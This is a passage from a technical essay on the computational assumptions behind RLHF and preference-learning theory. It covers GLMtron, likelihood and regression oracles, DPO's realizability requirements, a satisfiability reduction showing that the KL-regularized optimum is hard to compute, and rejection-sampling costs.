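It is probably unrealistic to assume a solver for this loss that works on arbitrary data. Kakade, Kanade and colleagues (2011) note in *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression* that without assumptions about the labels, the problem is at least as hard as learning parities with noise. Learning parities with noise means recovering a hidden set of bits from noisy reports of whether their sum is odd or even, which cryptographers believe is intractable.

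With realizable data, however, their algorithm GLMtron learns in polynomial time. Code a win as 1 and a loss as 0, start from w = 0 and repeat

w ← w + (1/m)·Σ (label − σ(w·z))·z,

where the sum runs over all m comparisons. A gradient step on the squared loss would also multiply each term by the slope of σ. If w·z = 10 and the label is 0, the prediction is badly wrong, but the slope is only about 0.000045, so the gradient step barely responds. GLMtron leaves the slope out and makes the full correction. (For the logistic function this is the same as a gradient step on log loss, which is convex.)

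The proof tracks the distance between w and the true weights. While the predictions are poor, each step reduces the squared distance by an amount that depends on the error. The squared distance is at most W² at the start, where W bounds the length of the true weight vector, and can't fall below zero, so the predictions can't stay poor for long. If each z has length at most 1, some iterate within about W√m steps has an expected squared error of about W/√m relative to the true win probabilities, ignoring logarithmic factors. Held-out comparisons show which iterate to keep.

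For W = 5, 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, the theorem requires roughly 740 passes over the data, ignoring constants. That is on the order of 10^11 operations, similar to the linear fit. The error bound is about 0.06 and doesn't depend on the number of features.

GLMtron can also run on a stream. Kakade shows in *The Perceptron for Generalized Linear Models and Single Index Models* that its total squared error is at most the squared length of the true weight vector if each outcome is the exact win probability. Human labels are noisy, so when Saha and Krishnamurthy list GLMtron as a possible oracle for MinMaxDB, they use a weaker bound on Reg(T) of about √T for weight vectors of length at most 1. MinMaxDB's regret is then about √(5K)·T^(3/4), which is worse than with exponential weights, but every step now runs in polynomial time.

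An optimization oracle for this class would have to find the lowest of possibly billions of local minima on any dataset. GLMtron is only a learning oracle, but that is all MinMaxDB needs. A theorem that assumed an optimization oracle here would therefore make preference learning look harder than it is.

### Doesn't gradient descent fit large networks anyway?

It often does, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. The hardness proofs don't contradict this, because they use datasets built to encode difficult combinatorial problems, which human comparisons have no particular reason to resemble. The proofs also concern finding the best weights for one specified small network, whereas a practitioner can use a larger one. Brand and colleagues prove that every ReLU architecture of fixed size can be replaced by one that can represent at least as much and can be trained optimally in polynomial time. However,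 the exponent may grow with the size of the network, and Goel and colleagues cite evidence that even improper learning becomes hard as the number of ReLUs increases.

The practical record supports assuming low error on new examples that resemble the training data. Low training error is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a network that reproduces every label has zero training loss but predicts a certain win for pairs on which people split two to one. Even held-out loss is hard to interpret without knowing how much people disagree. If they split two to one on every pair, the true preference function has a squared loss of 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89, so a held-out loss of 0.90 is excellent. If they split nine to one, the true function's loss is 0.36, and 0.90 is very poor. Asking several people about the same pair would help to distinguish these cases.

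MinMaxDB uses a bound on Reg(T) to set γ, but nobody can prove a useful one for a large network, so the user has to guess. If the true value is 100 times the guess, the regret bound is only about five times what it would be with the correct γ.

Success on held-out data is also better evidence for the offline oracle assumption than for the online one. As MinMaxDB learns, it shows strong candidates more often, so the pairs it needs to predict become less like the early ones. A network that was accurate on last month's comparisons may rank this month's top two responses poorly. Refitting on fresh batches, as Simchi-Levi and Xu's algorithm does, requires a weaker assumption.

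MinMaxDB gives its oracle real prompts, real responses and the labels that people gave, so experience with reward models is relevant. But other reductions construct their own datasets. Simchi-Levi and Xu point out that earlier algorithms based on classification repeatedly give their oracle altered copies of the data. A network's good record on human comparisons is little evidence that gradient descent will find a near-optimal fit to examples whose labels or weights an algorithm has made up.

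## What does a maximum-likelihood oracle over reward classes assume?

Given a set of human comparisons, a maximum-likelihood oracle returns the reward function in the class that maximizes the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood

ℓ(r) = Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response that the labeler preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and the sum runs over all comparisons. This is the same as minimizing the log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the actual label). If a reward function gives a response a 90% chance of winning, the loss on that comparison is about 0.1 if the response wins and 2.3 if it loses.

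### Linear rewards make the call easy

For linear rewards, as in GLMtron's setting, the probability that a beats b is σ(w·z), where w holds the weights and z is the difference between the two responses' features. With the same 0-or-1 labels, the loss on one comparison has

gradient (σ(w·z) − label)·z and Hessian σ(w·z)(1 − σ(w·z))·zzᵀ.

For each comparison, the second derivative of the log loss in any direction v is σ(w·z)(1 − σ(w·z))·(v·z)², which is never negative. The total log loss is therefore convex and the log-likelihood concave, however many comparisons there are. Xiong and colleagues maximize over weight vectors of length at most B, which form a convex set. The oracle is logistic regression, which standard methods solve in polynomial time, whereas squared loss on the same class can have billions of local minima.

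Restricting w to a ball ensures that a best w exists. Without a limit on length, if some w ranks every pair in the data correctly, 2w makes the labels even more probable, so there is no best w. A small penalty on the length also ensures this. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) derives that, at the optimum, the sum of (label − predicted probability)·z is zero apart from the penalty term. For example, if one feature records whether a response cites a source, the fitted model predicts as many wins for citing responses over non-citing ones as the labelers gave them.

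Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, estimate that one fit to T comparisons takes about T log T time, since coming within 1/T of the optimum takes about log T passes over the data. Refitting after every comparison therefore takes about T² log T time in total. Their method replaces the loss on old comparisons with a quadratic approximation, so each new comparison takes a fixed amount of time to process. On 6,400 comparisons, with features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it trained in 25 minutes and reached 70.4% accuracy, while refitting took 83 minutes and reached 69.8%.

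For a neural network, the loss is still convex in the rewards but not in the network's weights, so implementing the oracle involves the same difficulties as fitting a network by regression.

### From log loss to reward error

The policy-optimization step uses rewards, so it matters how far a small log loss pins them down. Take a pair whose true reward difference is u, and let v be the fitted difference. The expected log loss on this pair is

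L(v) = log(1 + e^v) − σ(u)·v.

Its derivative is σ(v) − σ(u), which is zero at v = u. Its second derivative is σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), the slope of the logistic function at v. If reward differences never exceed B in size, this slope is smallest at the ends of the interval, where it equals

γ = 1/(2 + exp(B) + exp(−B)).

L therefore rises at least as fast as a parabola with curvature γ, so L(v) − L(u) ≥ (γ/2)(v − u)². Averaging over pairs gives

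E[(v − u)²] ≤ (2/γ)·(excess log loss),

where the excess is the fitted reward's expected log loss minus the true reward's.

Suppose an algorithm needs reward differences with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1. The last column of this table is for a class F of 2^100 reward functions, with an excess of log|F|/n after n comparisons, ignoring constants.

| Largest reward difference B | Better response wins | γ | Excess log loss allowed | Comparisons |
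|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.00098 | 70,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.000033 | 2.1 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.00000023 | 305 million |

The worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons when the reward difference is 10, and about once in 8,100 when it is 9. In either case, a hundred labels on the pair will almost certainly all agree, so they can't show which difference is right.

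For linear rewards, the extra accuracy from the first row to the last takes only about twice as many passes, if the number of passes grows like the logarithm of the accuracy. But each pass has to cover over 4,000 times as many comparisons. For a neural network, nobody knows the smallest achievable loss, so nobody can check that the excess loss is below 0.00000023.

The bound is pessimistic if most pairs are close, because the slope at a difference of zero is 1/4. Papers also define B differently. Xiong and colleagues use B to bound the length of the weight vector, with features of length at most 1. Two such feature vectors can be 2 apart, so rewards can differ by 2B, which is why Li and colleagues put 2B in the exponent. Under that convention, B = 5 corresponds to the last row of the table.

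Li and colleagues also computed 1/γ while training their reward model and got about 172, give or take 85. That corresponds to a largest difference of about 5.1, close to the middle row. Xiong and colleagues' error bound grows like 1/γ, while Li and colleagues' bound grows like the square root of 1/γ. At 172, this makes Li and colleagues' bound about 13 times smaller.

None of this matters if the goal is only to predict which response people prefer. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard result that the predictor's accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2·excess log loss), a bound that does not depend on γ. An excess log loss of 0.0007 therefore lowers accuracy by at most 3.7 percentage points, whatever the range of the rewards.

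### Ways around the exponential factor

One remedy is to compare good responses with each other. Suppose the best response has reward 10, a good one has 9 and a typical response from the reference policy has 0. The best and good responses beat the typical one 99.995% and 99.988% of the time, so labels from those comparisons barely distinguish them. Compared directly, the best response beats the good one 73% of the time.

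Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, turn this into an algorithm. It trains a policy to beat responses from the reference policy, then uses the trained policy as the new opponent, and repeats this about R_max times, where R_max is the largest reward difference. They prove that the number of comparisons grows like R_max^7, the first polynomial bound for this problem. R_max^7 exceeds exp(R_max) until R_max reaches about 21, so at R_max = 10 the new bound grows more slowly than the exponential but is still larger. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, though an appendix relaxes this.

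Their experiment is consistent with this. Between the second and third rounds, the trained model's win rate against the initial model rose from 86.8% to 89.4% when one response in each pair came from the initial model, and from 87.0% to 91.2% when both came from the current model.

Another remedy is to time the labelers. People decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times carry information even when all the labels agree. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a psychological model in which the reward difference equals the average label (coded ±1) divided by the average decision time, up to a choice of units. For linear rewards, the variance of their estimate grows polynomially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate grows exponentially. In a one-feature example where every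 pair differs by 10 on the Bradley–Terry scale, their formulas give a variance about 1,100 times smaller than that of maximum likelihood. They tested the method on preferences between images. Long texts are harder because response time also depends on how long the text takes to read.

Some exponential factors are not caused by converting preferences to rewards. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes a measure of the reward class's complexity from the bound in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), but keeps a factor of e^(2/β), about 500 million at β = 0.1. The same factor appears in the 2026 paper's bound for numerical rewards, which involves no such conversion.

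In online logistic regression, any proper algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically must have a constant exponential in B. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, showed that improper algorithms can avoid this exponential factor. Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi (2020), in *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression*, made this practical, with regret of about B·log(Bn) and roughly d² + log n operations per example. The benefit for preference learning is limited because an improper predictor's win probabilities need not come from any reward function, so there may be no reward to pass to the policy-optimization step. The lower bound for proper methods also relies on labels that no logistic model explains, as *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (2023) points out, so it doesn't apply to realizable comparisons.

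### Can a regression oracle do the same job?

Let p be the true probability that a beats b and q the estimate. If the data are realizable, the excess log loss is the average KL divergence between p and q, which is at least 2(p − q)². Therefore

E[(p − q)²] ≤ (excess log loss)/2.

A likelihood oracle can thus stand in for a square-loss regression oracle on win probabilities, with no bound on the rewards.

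A small squared error guarantees a small excess log loss only if reward differences are bounded. If the worse response wins 1% of the time and the predictor assigns it 0%, the squared error is only 0.0001, but the expected log loss is infinite. If reward differences stay within B, so that the predicted probability q satisfies q(1 − q) ≥ γ, the excess log loss is at most E[(p − q)²]/γ, where p is the true probability. Using regression in place of likelihood then multiplies the error by up to 150 for B = 5 and 22,000 for B = 10.

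The gap is wider for reward differences. The general bound from squared error in probabilities has a factor of 1/γ², compared with 2/γ from log loss. For B = 5, these are about 22,600 and 300. A maximum-likelihood oracle is therefore better to assume when an algorithm needs rewards from Bradley–Terry comparisons, and for linear rewards it is also easier to build.

These conversions apply only to learning oracles. On arbitrary data, the reward function with the smallest log loss may not have the smallest squared error, so neither optimization oracle can simply replace the other. Saha and Krishnamurthy's regression oracle can handle cyclic preferences only because of the class it searches, and maximum likelihood over that class would handle them too.

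### DPO as likelihood over policies

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same likelihood but searches over policies. The Gibbs policy π for a reward r satisfies

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. With 10^470 responses, nobody can compute this sum term by term. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore minimizes the average of

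−log σ(β·log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β·log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))).

Each comparison requires four probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference policy. A language model computes them by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each response, without generating any text.

The reduction in computation is greatest for log-linear policies, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) for known features ψ. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) show in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* that the policy's own normalizing sum also cancels, leaving logistic regression on ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻) with an offset from the reference policy. The fit takes polynomial time even if drawing a single response from the fitted policy is intractable, so an efficient likelihood call over policies can leave the hard computation to the sampler.

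DPO fits only relative probabilities. At β = 0.1, predicting a 73% win rate requires a reward difference of 1, so the policy must multiply the odds of the preferred response y⁺ over the other response y⁻ by e^10, or about 22,000, compared with the reference policy. As Wills and colleagues point out, y⁺ can still be less probable than y⁻ afterwards, and both can lose probability to responses that nobody compared.

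### What does policy realizability add?

Reward realizability already assumes something about people's preferences. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model requires A to beat C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, no reward function fits, even though all three comparisons are consistent with ranking A first, B second and C third. Wills and colleagues measure this failure by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of responses, which must sum to zero under Bradley–Terry. Using a larger network doesn't reduce this error, though it can reduce others.

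DPO also needs the policy class to contain the Gibbs policy for the true reward, at the chosen β and π_ref. The policy's implied reward only has to match the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, which *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses in its proof. If the policy class consists of the Gibbs policies for every reward in the reward class, as in Xiong and colleagues' theory, reward realizability guarantees policy realizability. The policy condition is more demanding for language models, which write one token at a time.

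Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. For a math problem where a correct final answer has reward 1 and a wrong one 0, a reward model only has to judge the finished answer. The Gibbs policy has to weight each opening by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations. At β = 0.1, an opening that leads to a correct answer 1% of the time gets a weight of about 220, and one that leads there 10% of the time gets about 2,200. The policy must therefore encode how likely the reference policy is to succeed from every partial answer.

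If the policy class can't do this, DPO can make the model worse even with unlimited, accurate data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making the first response more likely makes the second, which is the best, less likely. Training starts at θ = 0. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO sets θ to about 1/β to match their reward difference. With β = 5, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 27%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.94. Fitting the three rewards first would have shown that θ should be negative.

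A larger policy class can also need more data. Nika and colleagues assume exact solvers and realizability for both two-stage RLHF and DPO. With d_R reward features and n comparisons, RLHF's estimation error is about √(d_R/n). With d_P policy features, DPO's is about d_P/(βn), which becomes √(d_P/n) if β is set to √(d_P/n). If the policy needs 100 times as many features as the reward, DPO then needs about 100 times as many comparisons as RLHF for the same estimation error.

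DPO can also have the advantage over two-stage RLHF. The InstructGPT team trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, and a reward model that much smaller may miss distinctions that the policy can express. Shi and colleagues prove that if the policy class contains the optimal policy but the reward class lacks the true reward, DPO with unlimited data finds the optimal policy, while two-stage RLHF can fail to.

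## Can the KL-regularized optimum be treated as one call?

DPO combines the policy step with the likelihood fit. Most theorems about RLHF keep the two separate and assume an oracle for the policy step. The policy improvement oracle of Xiong and colleagues returns the Gibbs policy for any reward function and every prompt. They call it "information-theoretical" because they use it to study how much one can learn from the data.

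Later papers often don't name the oracle. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that its guarantees are statistical and assume oracles for fitting rewards and computing uncertainty bonuses. It doesn't list an oracle for the Gibbs policy, which appears as one line of the algorithm, as though it required no computation.

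### Deriving the Gibbs policy

For a prompt x, the Gibbs policy is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) is the same normalizing sum over all responses as in DPO. Substituting r = β·log(π_r/π_ref) + β·log Z(x) into the objective gives, for any policy π,

E_π[r] − β·KL(π, π_ref) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π, π_r).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π_r, so the Gibbs policy π_r is the unique optimum and its value is β·log Z(x).

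Suppose a prompt has a bad response with reward 0 and a good one with reward 1, and the reference policy gives the good one a probability of 10%. At β = 0.5, the weights are 0.9 for the bad response and 0.1·e² ≈ 0.74 for the good one. Dividing 0.74 by the sum of the weights gives the good response a probability of 45%.

DPO avoids the enormous sum Z(x), which cancels when two responses are compared. Generating a response is harder. A program that stored only r, π_ref and β would contain a complete description of the Gibbs policy but no way to draw responses from it. The training loop needs those responses to collect comparisons, so the oracle has to turn a formula for relative probabilities into a sampler.

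The call is harder without a reward function. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong et al., 2024) assumes a "theoretical computation oracle" that solves a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response. At equilibrium the policy is again proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(f(x, y)/β), but f(x, y) is now y's chance of beating a response drawn from that same policy. The solver has to find a policy consistent with its own win rates, and it still has to handle the normalizing sum over responses.

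### What does an exact answer buy?

Let r* be the true reward, r̂ the fitted one and π̂ the policy that the oracle returns for r̂. Write J for the regularized objective under r*. Xiong and colleagues compare π̂ with any other policy π, such as the true optimum, by splitting the difference:

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] + (policy optimization error).

The last term, the policy optimization error, is π's score minus π̂'s on the objective with the fitted reward. By the identity above, π scores β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π, π̂) and π̂ scores β·log Z(x), so the error is −β·KL(π, π̂), averaged over prompts. This is never positive, so any shortfall of π̂ relative to π must come from errors in the reward.

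An inexact solver doesn't guarantee this. If it returns π̃ instead of π̂, the same algebra gives an error of

−β·KL(π, π̂) + β·KL(π̃, π̂).

The new term equals how far π̃ falls short of the best possible score on the fitted objective, so a solver within 0.01 of the optimum adds at most 0.01 to the bound. It is hard to confirm that a solver is that close. A developer can estimate π̃'s score by sampling from it, but can't compute the best possible score, β·log Z(x), because Z(x) is a sum over too many responses.

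Some guarantees require a far more accurate solver than others. Over a million rounds, a regret bound of order log T allows a total regret of only about 14, ignoring constants, so the solver's error can average only about 0.00001 per round. An error of 0.01 per round would add up to 10,000.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* relies on exactness in a second way. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every Gibbs policy keeps the probability of each response within a factor of exp(1/β) of its reference probability, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Because of this bound, the proof does not need optimism. A network trained by gradient descent can violate the bound, for example by driving a response's probability close to zero. The paper's simulations have six actions, so under the Bradley–Terry model, computing the exact policy requires summing only six terms.

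### Solving satisfiability with one call

The satisfiability problem asks whether any assignment of true and false to n variables makes a given logical formula true. It is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. It can also be expressed using the KL-regularized objective. The prompt is the formula, and the response is an assignment written as n tokens. The reference policy flips a fair coin for each variable, and the reward is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise.

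The rest of preference learning is trivial here. Checking an assignment is fast, and the reward is linear in a single feature, so the likelihood oracle only has to fit a logistic regression with one weight.

If exactly one assignment satisfies the formula, its probability under the Gibbs policy is

exp(1/β)/(exp(1/β) + 2^n − 1).

For n = 50, there are about 1.1 × 10^15 assignments.

| β | exp(1/β) | Probability of the satisfying assignment |
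|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 × 10^-15 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2 × 10^-11 |
| 0.03 | 3 × 10^14 | 0.21 |
| 0.02 (= 1/n) | 5 × 10^21 | 0.9999998 |

At β = 1/n, the weight e^n of a satisfying assignment grows faster than the number of other assignments, which is at most 2^n, so a draw from the Gibbs policy almost always satisfies the formula if it has a solution. Additional satisfying assignments make this even more likely. To solve satisfiability, one can call the oracle, draw a few responses and check them. If none works, the formula almost certainly has no solution. A polynomial-time implementation of the oracle would therefore give a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for all of NP, which complexity theorists consider about as unlikely as P = NP.

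Accepting an approximate optimum doesn't make the problem easier. At β = 1/n, the best achievable objective for a satisfiable formula is at least 1 − log 2, or about 0.31, while a policy that never satisfies the formula scores at most 0. A policy within 0.15 of the best must therefore satisfy the formula more than 15% of the time, so a few dozen draws from it would very likely include a solution.

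### Larger β and better reference policies

The example works only if exp(1/β) grows as fast as the number of possible responses. If β stays at 0.1 while n grows, the Gibbs policy is nearly uniform, and a solver that returned π_ref unchanged would be almost exactly right. For any reward between 0 and 1, rejection sampling needs at most about exp(1/β) draws from π_ref per response, which may be many but doesn't grow with the length of the response.

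Even at a constant β, however, the exact probabilities remain hard to compute. If k assignments satisfy the formula, each of the others has probability

1/(2^n + k·(exp(1/β) − 1)).

Given this number to enough decimal places, one could solve for k, the number of solutions, and counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. Assuming an oracle that returns approximate samples is therefore much weaker than assuming one that returns exact probabilities, and the training loop requires only samples.

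Large rewards can also make the problem harder when β is constant, because the difficulty depends on the range of the rewards divided by β. Ye and colleagues cite measurements from Anthropic in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's exceeded exp(25), or about 70 billion. A Gibbs policy can reach such a ratio only if its rewards span at least 25β.

The reference policy in the example is also the least informative possible. A model trained on solved puzzles might give the satisfying assignment a probability of 1%, and then about a hundred draws from π_ref would find it on average. Pretraining is supposed to raise the probability of good answers in this way. It can't do so for every formula, because a reference policy that did would itself solve satisfiability. Whether the call is feasible therefore depends on which prompts people ask and what the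 reference model has learned about them. The definition of the oracle covers every reward function and every reference policy, so it doesn't distinguish the feasible cases from the infeasible ones.

### One token at a time

Even if a developer could find the Gibbs policy, a language model of the intended form might be unable to express it. Foster and colleagues consider rewards that are a sum over token positions, with each term linear in known features of the text so far. In the natural policy class for these rewards, the probability of the next token at position h is proportional to its reference probability times exp(w_h·φ_h/β), where φ_h holds the features and w_h the weights. This corresponds to a standard transformer in which training changes only the last layer. Foster and colleagues show that the Gibbs policy for such a reward need not belong to this class.

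The Gibbs policy can lie outside the linear policy class even when responses have only two tokens. Suppose each token is 0 or 1, the reference policy is uniform, and the reward is 1 for the response 11 and 0 for the others. The features at the second position identify 11, but those at the first position are the same for both tokens. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy starts with 1 about 99.99% of the time, because only responses that start with 1 can earn the reward. Every policy in the linear class gives both first tokens the same probability, so it starts with 1 half the time. The best objective value in the class is 0.47, compared with 0.86 for the Gibbs policy.

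One extra feature would fix this case. For longer responses, the policy has to weight each opening by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations, as Shi and colleagues' math example showed. Foster and colleagues note that an autoregressive policy can always represent the optimum if it has access to the resulting value function, but this function may not be linear even when the reward is. In the satisfiability example, the value of a partial assignment depends on how many solutions remain, so computing it exactly requires counting them.

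A larger network can represent more complicated value functions, but a network that sampled from the Gibbs policy at β = 1/n for every formula would solve satisfiability. If polynomially many units were enough for this, every problem in NP would have polynomial-size circuits, which theorists also think unlikely. If they are right, better training would not help, because no network of reasonable size could represent the policy.

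The gap doesn't arise for policies defined over whole responses. Nika and colleagues show that the Gibbs policy is log-linear if the reference policy is log-linear and the policy's features can express every reward in the linear class. But normalizing a log-linear policy over whole responses also requires an enormous sum. According to Foster and colleagues, even a program that can draw the next token from any policy in the autoregressive class may be unable to sample from such a policy. Their algorithm draws only from π_ref, which generates text token by token.

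### What practitioners run instead

Xiong and colleagues discuss several practical methods that can stand in for the call. The most established is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It samples responses from the current policy, scores each one by r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and adjusts the network to make high-scoring responses more likely, while limiting how much each update changes the policy. Xiong and colleagues describe PPO as unstable and sensitive to details of the code. It can also require a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value network in memory at once.

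PPO can learn only from the responses it samples. In the satisfiability example with 50 variables, it would need about 10^15 samples from the initial policy to get its first reward. Until then, nothing in the rewards would move it away from π_ref, even though a much better policy exists.

Nika and colleagues prove convergence for a related gradient method with log-linear policies. After t steps, its distance from the optimal objective is at most of order exp(−t)/β. Each step uses a matrix with one column for each pair of a prompt in the data and a possible response, and the proof requires these columns to be linearly independent. They argue that this isn't restrictive because one can always construct features that satisfy it, but doing so takes at least as many features as there are columns. With 10^470 possible responses, the method would be as impractical as storing a separate number for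 each response.

In each round, iterative DPO refits the policy to all the comparisons so far, then draws new responses for people to compare. The fit also performs the policy step if policy realizability holds and gradient descent finds the minimum, but the method guarantees neither condition.

DPO is also less flexible than the oracle, because it takes a set of comparisons as input rather than a reward function. Xiong and colleagues extend it to handle a fitted reward minus an uncertainty penalty by adding a margin to each pair's loss. For an arbitrary reward function, a developer would have to generate pairs of responses, label them with that reward and train on the labels. The result would depend on which pairs the developer generated.

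The choice of reference policy matters too. Some versions of iterative DPO replace π_ref with the latest policy after every round. If the fitted reward stayed the same and every round were solved exactly, ten rounds would multiply the original reference probabilities by exp(10r/β), up to normalization. The resulting policy would be optimal for a penalty one-tenth as large, so the learner would be solving a different problem from the one in the theorem. Xiong and colleagues keep the original reference policy throughout.

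Given enough draws, rejection sampling produces exact samples from the Gibbs policy without training. It draws a response y from π_ref and accepts it with probability exp(−(R(x) − r(x, y))/β), where R(x) is the highest possible reward for the prompt. But this requires knowing R(x), and it can take many draws. Xiong and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.1, with a reward gap of 1 between an average response and the best one, it accepts only about one draw in 22,000. In practice, developers fix the number of candidates in advance, so the responses they keep may approximate the Gibbs policy poorly.

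To raise the acceptance rate, Xiong and colleagues lower β gradually. In the same example they would use eleven stages, each starting from the previous stage's distribution and accepting about 40% of draws. This reduces the number of draws only if a model can sample from each intermediate distribution. Otherwise every draw would have to survive all eleven stages, and the chance of that is 0.4^11, again roughly one in 22,000. The developer therefore trains a new model on the accepted responses at each stage, so the method is only as accurate as those models, and their errors can accumulate.

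These substitutes can produce better models. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, Xiong and colleagues reached a win rate of 34.79% on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, ahead of many larger models. But many different policies could achieve the same win rate, so it is weak evidence that the trained policy is close to the Gibbs policy.

### Is the shortcut justified?

The best defense of the oracle is that it separates the question of how many comparisons a learner needs from the question of how to compute the optimum. Because a solver's shortfall adds to the error, a bound on the number of comparisons can remain useful whichever solver a developer chooses. Xiong and colleagues prove, for instance, that the number of comparisons an actively exploring learner needs grows as d²/(γ²ε²), where d is the number of reward features, ε is the target error and γ is the smallest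 slope of the logistic function. The learner doesn't need an initial dataset that covers good responses. Both results are useful to know before paying for labels, and a faster optimizer wouldn't change either of them.

The hard problem is already part of preference learning and is not created by the reduction. Suppose an efficient preference learner returned a nearly optimal policy that could generate responses. Given any reward function in the learner's class, a program could simulate the labelers by flipping coins with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the learner would return a nearly optimal policy for that reward. An approximate version of the oracle therefore passes the necessity test. An algorithm that avoided calling the oracle would still have to solve satisfiability at β = 1/n.

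This defense justifies claims about data but not about running time. In this literature, "provably efficient" usually refers to regret or the number of comparisons, but it is easy to misread as a claim about running time. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reports much lower computational overhead than methods based on optimism or pessimism. Its method avoids constructing confidence bounds, but it still computes an exact optimal policy in every round.

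Xiong and colleagues define the call as returning an exact answer for any reward function, which treats a hard problem as a single step. A weaker assumption would be enough for most of the same theorems. The oracle would only have to handle the rewards that the algorithm passes to it, and for those it could return a sampler whose objective value is within δ of the best. If the final bound included δ, readers could see how accurate a solver has to be and whether PPO or rejection sampling could plausibly be that accurate.

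## How many samples from the reference model does the optimum cost?

The number of draws that rejection sampling needs depends mainly on the coverage coefficient C, the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probability of a response and the reference policy's. From the formula for the Gibbs policy,

C = max exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where the maximum runs over prompts and responses, and Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the reference policy's responses.

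If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, Z(x) is at least 1, so C is at most exp(R_max/β). C is also at most 1/p if the reference policy produces a top-scoring response with probability at least p on every prompt. In the table, good responses have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0, so R_max = 1.

| β | Ceiling exp(R_max/β) | C if 1% of reference responses are good | C if one in a million is good |
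|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 60 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 100 | 21,600 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 100 | 998,000 |

A smaller β raises the ceiling enormously, but C hardly changes once it is close to 1/p.

### What do the weak and strong oracles return?

Foster and colleagues study policies of the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(θ·φ(x, y)/β),

where φ(x, y) is a list of d features and θ a list of d weights. These are the Gibbs policies for linear rewards. The weak oracle draws from π_ref, and the strong one from π_θ for any θ the learner chooses. The learner sees the features of a response only after the sampler has produced it, so it can't search through all possible responses for free. As before, T_data counts reward requests and T_comp sampler calls.

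Any language model can serve as the weak oracle, since drawing a response of H tokens takes H ordinary next-token draws. But in the satisfiability example, the reward has a single feature, so one call to the strong oracle with θ = 1 and β = 1/n would very probably return a satisfying assignment if there is one. An algorithm that calls the strong oracle may therefore be impossible to run, even if it only asks for samples. Foster and colleagues' algorithms use the weak oracle, while their lower bound applies even to learners that have the strong one.

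### Rejection sampling, step by step

The rejection sampler that Xiong and colleagues describe needs to know the highest possible reward for each prompt. Foster and colleagues' version needs only a number M that is comfortably larger than C. Given a reward function r, a prompt x and a failure probability δ, it works as follows:

1. **Set the budget.** Let N = 4M·log(4/δ).
2. **Estimate the normalizer.** Draw N responses from π_ref and average their weights exp(r(x, y)/β). Call the average Ẑ.
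3. **Accept or reject.** Draw a new response y and accept it with probability exp(r(x, y)/β)/(M·Ẑ). Stop at the first acceptance or after N tries.
4. **Fall back.** If every try failed, return one more draw from π_ref.

For M = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, N is about 24,000. Steps 2 and 3 can each draw up to N samples, so one response can take about 48,000 draws, or 4.8 million tokens if responses are 100 tokens long.

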